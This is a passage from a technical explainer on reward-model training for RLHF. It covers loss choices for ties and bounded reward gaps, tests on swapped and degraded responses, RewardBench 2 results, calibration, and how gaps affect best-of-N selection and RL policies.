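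With the plain loss, a third pass over the data lowered accuracy on held-out MultiPref pairs but raised the RewardBench 2 score, mostly in the Focus category, which tests whether a response addresses its prompt. Kaufmann and colleagues conjecture that the model learned to detect off-topic responses during the extra training while overfitting to other patterns. If so, a model can slowly learn to reject responses like D from ordinary data, but it loses accuracy on ordinary pairs in the process. Adding mismatched responses to the data would be more direct.

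### Ties

Annotators often consider two responses equally good, and what a developer does with those judgments changes every measured gap. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use an extension of the Bradley–Terry model from 1967 that allows for ties:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+\theta\,e^{r(x,y_2)}},\qquad \theta\ge 1.$$

The probability that neither response wins is the probability of a tie. At $\theta=1$ there are no ties. At $\theta=2$, a third of comparisons between equally good responses end in a tie, and at $\theta=5$ two thirds do.

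Liu and colleagues prove that the plain loss underestimates every gap when annotators have no tie option and choose at random when they see no difference. The underestimate is at most $\ln\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, which is 0.22 for $\theta=2$ and 0.96 for $\theta=5$.

Many developers instead let annotators declare a tie and then drop those pairs, as in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The same model implies that this has the opposite effect. Among the comparisons that remain, the log-odds are

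$$g+\ln\frac{1+\theta e^{g}}{\theta+e^{g}},$$

which exceed the true gap by up to $\ln\theta$.

| | True gap | Forced choice, θ = 2 | Ties dropped, θ = 2 | Forced choice, θ = 5 | Ties dropped, θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| D | 6.9 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 8.5 |

The distortion is proportionally larger for the strong negative. At $\theta=5$, C's measured gap can range from 0.6 to 1.8, depending only on how the dataset handled the ties. A developer who sets D's gap relative to the worst strong negative should therefore check the handling of ties first.

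The practical evidence for modelling ties is limited. Liu and colleagues corrected for forced choices while training a very small language model with DPO on HH-RLHF. The model's accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 53% to 60% with $\theta=5$. However, when they had two larger language models label ties in that dataset, one labelled 847 and the other 3,553 of more than 160,000 pairs as ties. Ties that rare are hard to reconcile with $\theta=5$, so the correction may have helped for some other reason.

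### Limits on the size of the reward

The most direct way to stop a gap from growing is to penalise large rewards. Fan and colleagues, whose web-text negatives never win a comparison, add the squares of the rewards to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)+c\,\big(r(x,y_c)^2+r(x,y_r)^2\big),\qquad c=0.01.$$

For a single pair, the penalty is smallest when the two rewards lie equally far above and below zero. The best gap for a negative with win rate $p$ then satisfies

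$$\sigma(-g)=p+c\,g.$$

If the negative never wins, the gap stops growing at about 3.4 for $c=0.01$ and about 5.2 for $c=0.001$. More comparisons don't raise this limit, because the penalty grows in proportion to their number.

Like any low cap, a limit of 3.4 leaves little room below the strong negatives. The model would predict a 20% chance that garbled text beats a negative that wins one time in ten, compared with 4% for $c=0.001$.

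When Fan and colleagues removed the penalty, their model's highest gain on RewardBench 2 fell from 7.7 points to 6.4. The difference was larger when they used the rewards to select the best of up to 32 answers to grade-school mathematics problems. With the penalty, accuracy rose with the number of candidates and then levelled off, for a best gain of more than 5 points. Without it, accuracy peaked after a few candidates, for a best gain of 2.8 points, and then fell below that of randomly chosen answers.

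The team uses the penalty to prevent both drift and overconfident gaps. The penalty must have changed the order of the candidates for each problem, because they all share a prompt and drift therefore can't explain the selection result. Fan and colleagues suggest that it removed a few undeservedly high rewards, which are more likely to turn up as the number of candidates grows. The ablation covers one type of training data, in which all the negatives are mismatched, so the benefit may be smaller when human comparisons also limit the rewards.

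Hong and colleagues propose a related penalty that keeps the sum of the rewards in each batch close to zero. Their main experiment used a strong existing reward model in place of human judgment. Models trained with the penalty agreed with that reward model more than models trained with four other losses did, on both familiar and new prompts and on responses from both familiar and new language models.

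A developer who wants to copy this penalty should check the formula first, because the printed formula and gradient don't match. The formula squares the average reward of the batch, so a chosen response at +8 and a rejected one at −8 incur no penalty, and the gap between them can keep growing. The gradient is that of an average of squared rewards, as in the formula that Fan and colleagues use, and only that version directly limits gaps.

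The team also trained an eight-billion-parameter model with penalties of different weights and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark of pairs with subtle differences.

| Penalty weight | Hard pairs (%) | Normal pairs (%) | Easy pairs (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

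The overall score barely changed, but the penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs by 7.9 points and lowered it on easy pairs by 6.5. Hong and colleagues consider this worthwhile because accuracy on hard pairs better predicts how well a language model trained with the reward will perform. Even the easy pairs in RM-Bench are much closer than A and D, so the table doesn't show that a penalty makes a model accept a recipe as an answer to a question about the Moon. Still, the drop on easy pairs is a reason to test for that before choosing a heavy penalty.

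Another loss in the same study divides the gap by the combined size of the two rewards, $\sqrt{r_c^2+r_r^2}$, before applying the logistic function. Doubling both rewards doubles the gap but leaves this loss unchanged, because it depends only on the rewards' order and relative sizes. The divided gap can't exceed $\sqrt2$, so the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred is never more than about 80%. This loss did worse than the plain one in every test.

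### Fixed targets and a zero point

Developers can also set the rewards directly. Before comparing responses, the annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* rated each one from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. Wang and colleagues used a squared loss to train a model to predict these ratings. The model scored 93.0% on RewardBench, slightly above the best pairwise model built on the same language model.

Ratings cap the gap at about 4 and, unlike win rates, reflect how bad a response is. C might get a 1 for being on topic and D a 0, even if both lost every comparison with A. But the scale is coarse. When two responses had the same rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

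A rule can supply the ratings for weak negatives. In *Reinforcement Learning without Human Feedback for Last Mile Fine-Tuning*, Solway (2024) trained a reward model for summaries with a target of 1 for every token of a reference summary and 0 for every token of a bad one. The bad summaries were random tokens, summaries of other texts, summaries with their words shuffled, summaries that ended in repetition, and copies of the input. The intended gap is therefore 1 per token for all five kinds.

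A language model trained with this reward wrote better summaries than one trained only to imitate the references, but trimming the second model's summaries removed the difference. Solway did not compare the squared loss with a pairwise one. The reward model's training data also contained no plausible but wrong summaries, so training did not determine what score between 0 and 1 a response like C should get.

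A developer who prefers a pairwise loss can fix the gap by assuming a win rate $\varepsilon$ for the negative:

$$\mathcal{L}=-(1-\varepsilon)\ln\sigma(g)-\varepsilon\ln\sigma(-g).$$

This technique is called label smoothing. If we assume that a mismatched response would win one comparison in a hundred, the target gap is 4.6, and a wider gap raises the loss. RRM's ties are the special case $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$. Smoothing adds imaginary mistakes to keep the gap finite, unlike the correction for random answers that Christiano and colleagues used, which removes the effect of real mistakes from the gap.

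None of the pairwise losses can tell whether a response is good enough, because they depend only on differences. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, solve this by letting annotators reject every response they see. Rejection has a fixed reward of 0, so the probability of choosing response $y_i$ from a set of $J$ is

$$P(y_i)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

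A response's reward is then the log-odds that an annotator would choose it over rejecting everything, and a positive reward means it is acceptable. If annotators accept A 95% of the time when they see it alone, its reward is 2.9. With the gaps from the running example, C's reward is 1.8 and D's is −4.0, so annotators would accept C 86% of the time and D 2% of the time.

The zero point also makes D's gap easier to measure, because an acceptance rate of one in fifty takes far fewer judgments to estimate than a win rate of one in a thousand. But if nobody ever accepts D, its reward again has no lower limit.

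Rho and Lee warn against rebalancing such data. Duplicating every rejection would lower all the rewards by $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and make some acceptable responses appear unacceptable. Adding mismatched responses labelled as rejected is different in principle, because it doesn't change how often annotators rejected the existing responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* offered annotators a similar option, "neither response is valid", but left out of training those judgments, which would have been useful for setting a zero point.

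### C and D under each loss

The table shows the gap below A that minimizes each loss, treating each pair separately. C wins one comparison in four. D appears twice, once with one win in a thousand and once with no wins. The second column names which of the four possible targets each loss comes closest to: matching the log-odds, a minimum gap, a cap, or the correct order.

| Loss | Target | C | D, one win in 1,000 | D, no wins |
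|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Log-odds | 1.1 | 6.9 | No limit |
| Weighted by strength, equal for wins and losses | Log-odds | 1.1 | 6.9 | No limit |
| Margin of 1 for C and 3 for D | Minimum | 1.8 | 9.9 | No limit |
| Hinge at 4 | Minimum | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 or more |
| Gap divided by reward size | Order | Any | Any | Any |
| Size penalty, c = 0.01 | Cap | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Size penalty, c = 0.001 | Cap | 1.1 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
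| Label smoothing, ε = 0.01 | Log-odds with an assumed win rate | 1.1 | 4.5 | 4.6 |

The target gap with an outside option is also the log-odds, while using ratings caps the gap. *ResponseRank* targets the correct order of both the rewards and the gaps.

A light size penalty and label smoothing both keep C's gap close to what the annotators' labels imply, and both give D a finite gap that leaves room for larger gaps on the strong negatives. When a gap exceeds its target, smoothing pulls it back with a force of at most 0.01, while the pull from a size penalty keeps increasing with the gap. The penalty therefore protects better against a few extreme rewards.

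A developer can use different losses for different pairs. Human comparisons contain information about win rates, so the plain loss suits them, or the weighted loss if the annotators recorded preference strength. The label on a mismatched pair comes from a rule, so the developer can assume that the mismatched response wins 1% of the time without overriding anyone's judgment. A size penalty of about 0.001 can then apply to all the pairs. No experiment described here tested this combination, and the right penalty depends on how the training code averages the loss, so the developer should measure the resulting gaps on new prompts.

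## Testing a trained reward model on weak negatives

Accuracy on held-out human comparisons barely measures how a reward model handles weak negatives, because those comparisons contain so few of them. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained reward models that agreed with people on 75.6% of ordinary test pairs. The same kind of model was right only 53.6% of the time when choosing between a prompt's own answer and the answer to a similar prompt. A developer therefore needs a separate test, which requires no new annotation, though someone has to read the failures.

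### Building the test sets

The developer starts with held-out human comparisons, in which each prompt has a chosen response (the good response) and a rejected one (the strong negative). They remove any prompt that closely resembles one in the training data, then make weak negatives in three ways.

1. **Random swaps.** Pair the prompts at random and exchange their chosen responses, so that each good response is also the weak negative for the other prompt. Exclude generic replies that would fit both.

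2. **Similar swaps.** Do the same with prompts that resemble each other but need different answers. Shen, Chen and colleagues measured similarity with a sentence-embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, and kept pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9. The upper limit removes most paraphrases, whose answers would be interchangeable. Someone should still read a sample, because a swapped response that happens to answer its new prompt isn't a weak negative.

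3. **Degraded text.** Damage the good response itself by shuffling its words or by repeating one sentence until it reaches the original length. Include copies of the prompt as well, since a model that rejects shuffled words may still accept an echo. Report each kind of damage separately.

The test has to compare the two answers under both prompts. Suppose a reward model ignores prompts and always gives the Moon answer A a higher reward than the rice instructions D. It ranks them correctly under the Moon question and incorrectly under the rice question, so it scores 50%. If the developer tested only the Moon question, the model would score 100%.

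Swapped responses should also differ in length by no more than about 10% and have the same format, such as numbered lists or blocks of code. Swapping in both directions already stops a preference for length from raising the score, but that preference can still cause failures unrelated to relevance. Degraded responses aren't swapped, so a truncated one could lose simply because it is shorter. Shuffling the words avoids this problem because it keeps the length the same.

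A few hundred prompts are enough to find a common failure. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 weak negatives without a failure. Human comparisons would require the same number, but weak negatives can be labeled by a rule, so the test only requires running the reward model. Even a reward model that passes the whole test may give high rewards to low-quality text, because an adversarial search could find inputs that a fixed test misses.

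### Three numbers to report

Rewards are comparable only within a prompt, so the developer calculates two gaps for each prompt. The strong gap is the good response's reward minus the strong negative's, and the weak gap is its reward minus the weak negative's. Each test set then gets three numbers:

- how often the weak negative outscores the good response
- how often the weak negative outscores the strong negative
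- the median weak gap divided by the median strong gap

For random swaps, the first two should be very close to zero. If C should score 1.1 below A and D should score 6.9 below A, then D should score 5.8 below C. A developer who compares responses only with the good one, A, would miss a model that places D between A and C.

The ratio shows whether the model scores a recipe much lower than a plausible mistake. Gaps of 6.9 and 1.1 give a ratio of about 6. A light size penalty lowers it to between 4 and 5, and a heavier one to about 3. A ratio near 1 means the gap between A and D is about the same as the gap between A and C. Similar swaps should produce a lower ratio than random ones, since some similar swaps are actually strong negatives.

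The ratio stays the same if every reward is multiplied by ten, so it can be used to compare reward models with different scales. It becomes unstable when the median strong gap is close to zero, which may happen if annotators found many pairs nearly equal. The developer should publish the two medians alongside the ratio.

### An example with invented scores

The rewards below are invented. They describe a random-swap test on ten prompts.

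| Prompt | Good response | Strong negative | Weak negative | Strong gap | Weak gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 3.0 | −4.2 | 1.1 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.2 | −5.1 | 1.4 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 4.1 | −2.9 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −6.0 | −0.4 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 1.7 | −4.8 | 1.6 | 8.1 |
| 6 | 0.9 | −0.3 | −7.0 | 1.2 | 7.9 |
| 7 | 4.4 | 3.4 | −3.3 | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
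| 9 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.3 | −0.2 |

The average weak gap is 5.6, which seems large enough. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a weak negative with a gap of that size would win about one comparison in 260. The median weak gap is 7.75, about 6.7 times the median strong gap of 1.15, which is close to the ratio expected from the log-odds.

Yet the weak negative gets the highest reward for prompts 9 and 10, and it beats the strong negative for prompt 8. The failure rates are therefore 20% against the good response and 30% against the strong negative. Neither the average nor the median gap shows this, because the gaps for the other seven prompts are very wide.

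Averaging probabilities is less misleading than averaging gaps. The weak negative's predicted win rate, calculated from its gap, is 69% for prompt 9, 55% for prompt 10, 21% for prompt 8 and less than 0.1% for each of the others. The average is 15%, far higher than one in 260.

The next step is to read the failures. The weak negative for prompt 9 might be a polished list with headings, in which case the model is rewarding the format. The one for prompt 10 might be a request for more detail that would suit almost any question, in which case the problem is in the test set and the pair should be removed. Training on more random swaps might fix the first problem, but only if the added swaps include polished lists like that one.

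### Similar prompts with swapped responses

Shen, Chen and colleagues built a test called Contrast Instructions. One example pairs "What does RAM stand for in computing?" with the same question about ROM, and a reward model passes if it scores "Random Access Memory" above "Read-Only Memory" for the first question. The team made such pairs from four datasets and fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model from 2023, as a reward model on each dataset. The table shows how often the model and people picked the response written for the prompt.

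| Dataset | Standard reward model (%) | With both remedies (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange questions | 50.1 | 53.6 | 81.0 |
| WMT translations | 56.4 | 60.4 | 89.0 |
| Twitter paraphrases | 60.1 | 62.9 | 83.0 |
| RealSumm news summaries | 47.7 | 52.6 | 78.0 |
| Average | 53.6 | 57.3 | 82.8 |

The human figures come from a majority vote of three of the researchers on 100 examples. They show that many of these swapped responses aren't weak negatives. One example pairs two German sentences about the same Indonesian earthquake, and both translations report 410 deaths. A negative that wins 17% of its comparisons should have a reward only 1.6 below that of the better response. But another example pairs a news story about a woman who lost her home in a storm with one about a couple's fertility treatment. Each summary is plainly wrong for the other story, but the model did no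 better than chance on that dataset.

The team also held the response fixed and tested which of the two prompts gave it the higher reward. The model was right 49.4% of the time, compared with 81.7% for people. However, the standard loss doesn't change when a constant is added to all the rewards for one prompt, so a model could rank all responses perfectly under each prompt and still fail this test.

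The first of the two remedies, ConvexDA, makes five versions of each training example by replacing words in the responses with synonyms. It maps the versions to points in a plane and trains on one from the outer edge instead of the original. The second, RewardFusion, is applied after training. It finds training examples almost identical to the response being scored and averages their rewards with that response's reward, giving more weight to closer matches. Neither remedy trains on swapped responses. Together they raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, about an eighth of the gap between the model's accuracy and people's.

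Training the reward model directly on swapped StackExchange examples had a clearer effect on the language model later trained with it. Raters preferred this language model's answers in 42% of comparisons and those of a model trained with the standard reward in 31%. They judged its answers more useful, but relevance was 92% for both. The standard reward model's poor score on swaps had not made its language model's answers less relevant, presumably because the language model rarely wrote off-topic answers in the first place.

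Contrast Instructions is no longer very useful for measuring how good reward models are, because the released models in *Poolwise* nearly always scored a response highest under its own prompt. The design is still useful, as is the warning that ordinary test accuracy can hide a complete failure.

### Preferences that survive a change of prompt

A reward model can also give the right response a much higher reward for reasons unrelated to the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on the public reward model QRM-Llama3-8B, using two of its training datasets. They kept each pair of responses but replaced the prompt with a random one. The reward gaps stayed centred on their original values.

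The team splits each gap into two parts. The prompt-free gap depends only on the two responses, and the prompt-related gap is whatever remains:

$$\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2)=\Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_1,y_2)+\Delta r_{\text{rel}}(x,y_1,y_2).$$

Many splits would satisfy this equation. Mao and colleagues choose the one in which the prompt-related part, averaged over prompts, favours neither response:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2)-\Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_1,y_2)\big)\big]=\tfrac12.$$

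The left side falls steadily as the prompt-free gap rises, so a binary search can solve for that gap without training another model. The average is over probabilities because a single prompt with a very large gap could dominate an average of gaps.

Suppose a reward model scores A 9 points higher than D under the Moon question and 1 point higher under the question about cooking rice. With equal weight on the two prompts, the prompt-free gap is the average of the two gaps, 5. The prompt-related gap is +4 under the Moon question and −4 under the rice question. The prompt shifts the scores toward the response that fits, but this effect is smaller than the model's general tendency to score A higher. The gap of 9 would look excellent in a test that used only the Moon question.

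Strictly, the average should give more weight to prompts that are likely to have produced both responses. Developers seldom know those probabilities, so for most datasets the method gives the original prompt a fixed weight and divides the remaining weight equally among randomly chosen prompts. The size of the prompt-free gap therefore depends partly on this weighting.

A large prompt-free gap can be correct. E is garbled and should score below A whatever the question, so nearly all of the gap between them can be prompt-free. The gap between A and D should change sign when the rice question replaces the Moon question. The gap between A and C should also change sign when the question is "What causes a lunar eclipse?", which C answers correctly.

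Mao and colleagues use the split to decide which human comparisons to train on at each step. They calculate the prompt-free gap between the chosen and rejected responses, sort the pairs into low and high groups, and train on the low group. A negative prompt-free gap means the model is biased towards the rejected response, so training on that pair corrects the bias. They return the high group to the pool for a limited number of later attempts, because training on those pairs could strengthen a preference that ignores the prompt.

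A small experiment shows the mechanism. The team added copies of half of the comparisons in an ordinary dataset, with the labels reversed. Each copy's prompt included an added instruction to give the longest or shortest possible response, whichever made the reversed label correct. A model that took the prompts into account could therefore learn from both versions. With ordinary training, the added copies lowered the average RewardBench score from 52.0% to 46.4%. The selective method avoided almost all of that drop, scoring 51.6%.

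On a general dataset of 300,000 comparisons, a reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 72% on RewardBench with ordinary training, 77% with RRM's shuffled responses and 82% with the selective method. Mao and colleagues suggest that RRM's mismatched pairs disturb the preferences learned from people, whereas their method trains only on human comparisons. They did not report how often their model prefers a mismatched response, so a developer can't assume that the higher average comes with a lower reward for D. They also caution that a reward may not be a simple sum of two parts, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a score.

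### Changing the conversation before a response

Reward models for chatbots read a whole conversation, and a small change in it can make a good response wrong. In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a standard reward model on HH-RLHF and edited some conversations by hand. In one, a user asks for tips on switching to a plant-based diet, and a response about meal preparation and nutrients received a reward of 3.06. When the team changed the conversation so that the user asks how else to reduce their environmental impact, the same response still received 2.91.

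The example is striking but weak evidence, because it compares rewards across two prompts. The model might have given every response to the new question a higher reward, in which case 2.91 could be a poor score. Checking this would require scoring a good answer to the new question as well.

A second experiment avoids this problem. It uses a dataset in which the same two responses appear in two scenarios, and the better response in one scenario is the worse one in the other. The reward model failed to reverse its preference in 81% of cases. This result depends only on the sign of the gap within each prompt, so no constant can explain it. However, both responses are plausible, so the experiment tests strong negatives that depend on the context.

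Dou and colleagues also deleted increasing amounts of the conversation, starting from the beginning. Accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 72.0% to 68.5% with 90% of the conversation removed, and to 61.8% with 97% removed. The small drop is partly to be expected, because the information needed to judge a response tends to come near the end of a conversation, and the last tenth often contains the user's latest request. But 61.8% is still well above chance with almost none of the conversation left, so many of these comparisons are predictable from the responses alone.

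The team's remedy, AttnRM, adds two terms to the training loss. One raises the model's attention to the parts of the conversation that another language model has marked as relevant, and the other spreads this attention more evenly. In the diet example, the reward for the unsuitable response fell from 2.89 to 1.57 when the conversation changed. On four test sets from outside the training data, average accuracy rose modestly, from 58.8% to 60.7%. The team didn't report the scenario test for AttnRM.

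### Focus and Ties in RewardBench 2

The public benchmark *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six categories, two of which partly overlap with this test. Most prompts have one correct response and three wrong ones, and a model gets credit for a prompt if it gives the correct response the highest reward.

Focus has 495 prompts and resembles the similar-swap test. A language model rewrites each prompt slightly, and answers to the rewritten versions become the wrong responses. For a question about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, one wrong response discusses the bomb's effects on international relations, another its environmental effects, and the third changes in American public opinion. All three are fluent and closely related to the topic. Malik and colleagues checked the method by hand but did not check every example.

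The older *RewardBench* (2024) has an easier kind of comparison. In one subset, the chosen responses come from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected ones from Alpaca 7B. Their win rates on the AlpacaEval leaderboard were 97.7% and 26.5%. If both rates are against the same opponent, the models are 4.8 apart in log-odds, and Alpaca would win about one comparison in 120 against GPT-4 Turbo. The rejected responses are therefore weak negatives on average, but they still address the right question, so a high score on this subset doesn't show that a reward model would reject D.

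Ties has 102 prompts that each have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." The score depends on whether every correct answer outscores every wrong one, and on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.2, "violet" 3.8 and "brown" 2.0. The spread among the correct answers is 1.2, and the lowest-scoring of them is 1.8 above "brown", so the model passes both checks. If "brown" scored 3.0 instead, the order would still be right, but the gap of 0.8 would be smaller than the spread. The score would then depend more on which correct colour the answer gave than on whether the colour was correct.

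Ties is unusual among benchmark categories because its score depends on the size of the gaps as well as the order. The score compares one gap with another, so it stays the same if every reward is doubled and can't be used to tell whether the gaps are too wide overall. It can also conflict with the log-odds. In the running example, the clumsy but correct answer B should be 0.85 below A, and the wrong answer C should be 1.1 below A. C is then only 0.25 below B, so a reward model that predicted these annotators' preferences perfectly would fail the second check. The model would pass easily with D in place of C, since D should be 6.9 below A.

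The scores in the table are from Malik and colleagues, except for those in the last row. Those are from *BiArbiter* (2026), a study of a four-billion-parameter scoring model.

| Model | Focus (%) | Ties (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 97.0 | 90.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 96.6 | 67.4 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
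| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| BiArbiter-4B | 95.6 | 78.8 |

The best reward models make very few errors on Focus. A score of 98.4% leaves about eight failures in 495 prompts, and some of those may be due to faults in the benchmark. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, general-purpose models from 2025, did worse. Malik and colleagues found that language models asked to rate responses from 1 to 10 often gave several the same rating, which earns only partial credit, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that these models favoured off-topic answers.

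Models have more room to improve on Ties, and a high Focus score doesn't guarantee a good Ties score, as the smaller Skywork model shows most clearly. *BiArbiter* reports that its model's Ties score fell from 87.2% for the frozen base model to 78.8% after training, and attributes the drop to a trade-off from sharpening margins. Training that widens gaps can also push the scores of correct answers apart, which is a reason to measure the spread among good responses whenever a developer changes the loss.

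The benchmark as a whole is not yet saturated, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which covers 188 test subjects. In a comparison published in June in *Skill-RM* (2026), the larger Skywork model was still the strongest conventional reward model, scoring 84.1% overall.

Training data affects Focus more than model size does. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models on two collections of comparisons. Among those built from the same eight-billion-parameter model, the best one trained on the Tulu collection scored 71.3% on Focus, and the best one trained on the much smaller Skywork collection scored 93.7%. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on Tulu scored only 63.2%.

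A second pass over the data also raised the Focus score by 4 to 13 points in four of five setups, and the exception used the highest learning rate. This result supports the conjecture from *ResponseRank* that extra training slowly teaches a model to detect off-topic responses. The column headings printed for this experiment are out of order, but the scores match those in another table.

### Calibration at large gaps

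A reward model is calibrated if the gap between two responses' rewards predicts how often annotators choose the one with the higher reward. To check this, a developer groups held-out comparisons by gap size and measures this rate in each group. It should be about 73% at a gap of 1, 95% at a gap of 3, and 99.3% at a gap of 5.

Bai, Jones and colleagues made this comparison in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced HH-RLHF. Their reward models were very well calibrated when trained only on helpfulness comparisons. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, meaning people agreed with them more often than the reward gaps predicted. These results apply to comparisons like those in the training data, but the Nemotron model that Xu and Kankanhalli tested on the same dataset was far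 too confident.

Large gaps are hard to check precisely. Suppose 2% of judgments are coin flips. Annotators will choose the lower-scored response in about 1.7% of comparisons if a gap of 5 is correct, and in 1.1% if a gap of 7 is correct. In 1,000 comparisons, that is about 17 times versus 11, a difference that chance could easily produce. Gross overconfidence is much easier to detect. If annotators choose the lower-scored response in 25 of 100 comparisons where the gap is above 5, the gaps are too wide, whatever the lapse rate.

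Calibration on ordinary comparisons also doesn't extend to mismatched responses. A large gap between two responses to the same question may reflect an obvious error in one of them, and the model has seen many such pairs. The gap between A and D instead depends on how the network generalises, or on a rule that the developer chose. In Shen, Chen and colleagues' experiments on two datasets with human quality ratings, standard reward models had rank correlations with the ratings of 0.46 and 0.36, and the disagreement was greatest among responses of similar quality. The models could usually tell good responses from clearly bad ones, but were close to chance when the bad response was a good answer to another prompt.

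A developer should therefore plot calibration separately for ordinary comparisons and for the swapped sets. In the swapped sets, the average predicted win rate of the weak negatives should be as low as their true win rate. Including a few hundred weak negatives in a human comparison would put an upper bound on the true rate and also measure the lapse rate. If people choose the weak negative in 1% of comparisons and the model predicts 15%, as in the invented example, the cause is probably a few badly ranked responses, which widening the typical gap further won't fix.

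## What the gap does in best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning

Once a weak negative has the lowest reward, lowering its reward further usually changes little. The main exception is training that rescales rewards within small groups of responses, where one very low reward shrinks the differences between the others. Most of the harm comes from the few weak negatives that get high rewards.

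### Best-of-N selection

Suppose a language model responds to the Moon question with one rice recipe and four reasonable answers, which have rewards of 2.0, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2. Best-of-N selection returns the answer with a reward of 2.0 whether the recipe scores −3 or −13, so gaps of 5 and 15 have the same effect. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, however small its gaps.

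But if the recipe scores 2.1, the user gets the recipe. Sampling more responses makes this more likely. Suppose 1% of a model's responses are weak negatives, and the reward model scores 1% of those above every good answer. Best-of-N then selects a weak negative 0.6% of the time with 64 samples and 9.5% of the time with 1,000. As in the earlier ten-prompt test, a large typical gap doesn't prevent such failures.

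The size of the gap matters if the developer adds several rewards together. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the developer ranks responses by helpfulness plus harmlessness. A rice recipe might score 4 higher than a good answer on harmlessness. It would then win by 1 if it scored 3 lower on helpfulness, but lose by 2.9 if it scored 6.9 lower.

### The ideal policy in reinforcement learning

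Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, which researchers call the policy. The usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give the policy that maximizes this objective:

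$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. At $\beta=1$, a gap of 5 cuts a response's weight relative to the better response to 0.7% of what it was, and a gap of 10 cuts it to 0.005%. The table shows what happens to a weak negative that makes up 1% of the starting model's responses if all the other responses have equal rewards.

| Reward of the weak negative | Change in relative weight | Share under the ideal policy |
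|---|---|---|
| 10 below the others | × 0.00005 | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 5 below | × 0.007 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 2 below | × 0.14 | 1 in 730 |
| 5 above | × 148 | 60% |
| 10 above | × 22,000 | 99.6% |

Widening the gap from 5 to 10 removes about one bad response per 15,000 responses. Scoring the same weak negative 5 points too high makes it the most common response. A smaller KL penalty makes wide gaps even less necessary, because a gap of 0.5 at $\beta=0.1$ has the same effect as a gap of 5 at $\beta=1$. Real training stops before it reaches the ideal policy, so the gap can still affect how quickly weak negatives disappear.

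### Errors at the top and bottom of the scale

Zhang and colleagues use this exponential weighting to compare errors at the two ends of the reward. They assume that the true rewards of the starting model's responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that a flawed reward model hands out the same rewards in the wrong order. If $t(u)$ is the true reward of a response that the reward model scores $u$, the ideal policy's win rate against the starting model is

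$$\frac{\int_0^1 t(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}.$$

The exponential gives most of the weight to responses with a high $u$. The formula yields these win rates for a reward model that ranks part of the scale in reverse:

| Part in reverse order | Win rate at β = 0.1 (%) | Win rate at β = 0.02 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| Worst 10% | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| Worst half | 89.8 | 98.0 |
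| Best 10% | 89.0 | 91.9 |
| Best half | 59.5 | 52.0 |

By this argument, it hardly matters whether a reward model puts the rice instructions (D) above or below the garbled text (E), or how far either is below the Earth's-shadow answer (C), as long as D and E both stay near the bottom. A reward of 0.99 for the rice instructions would matter, because it would be an error at the top of the scale even though the answer is bad.

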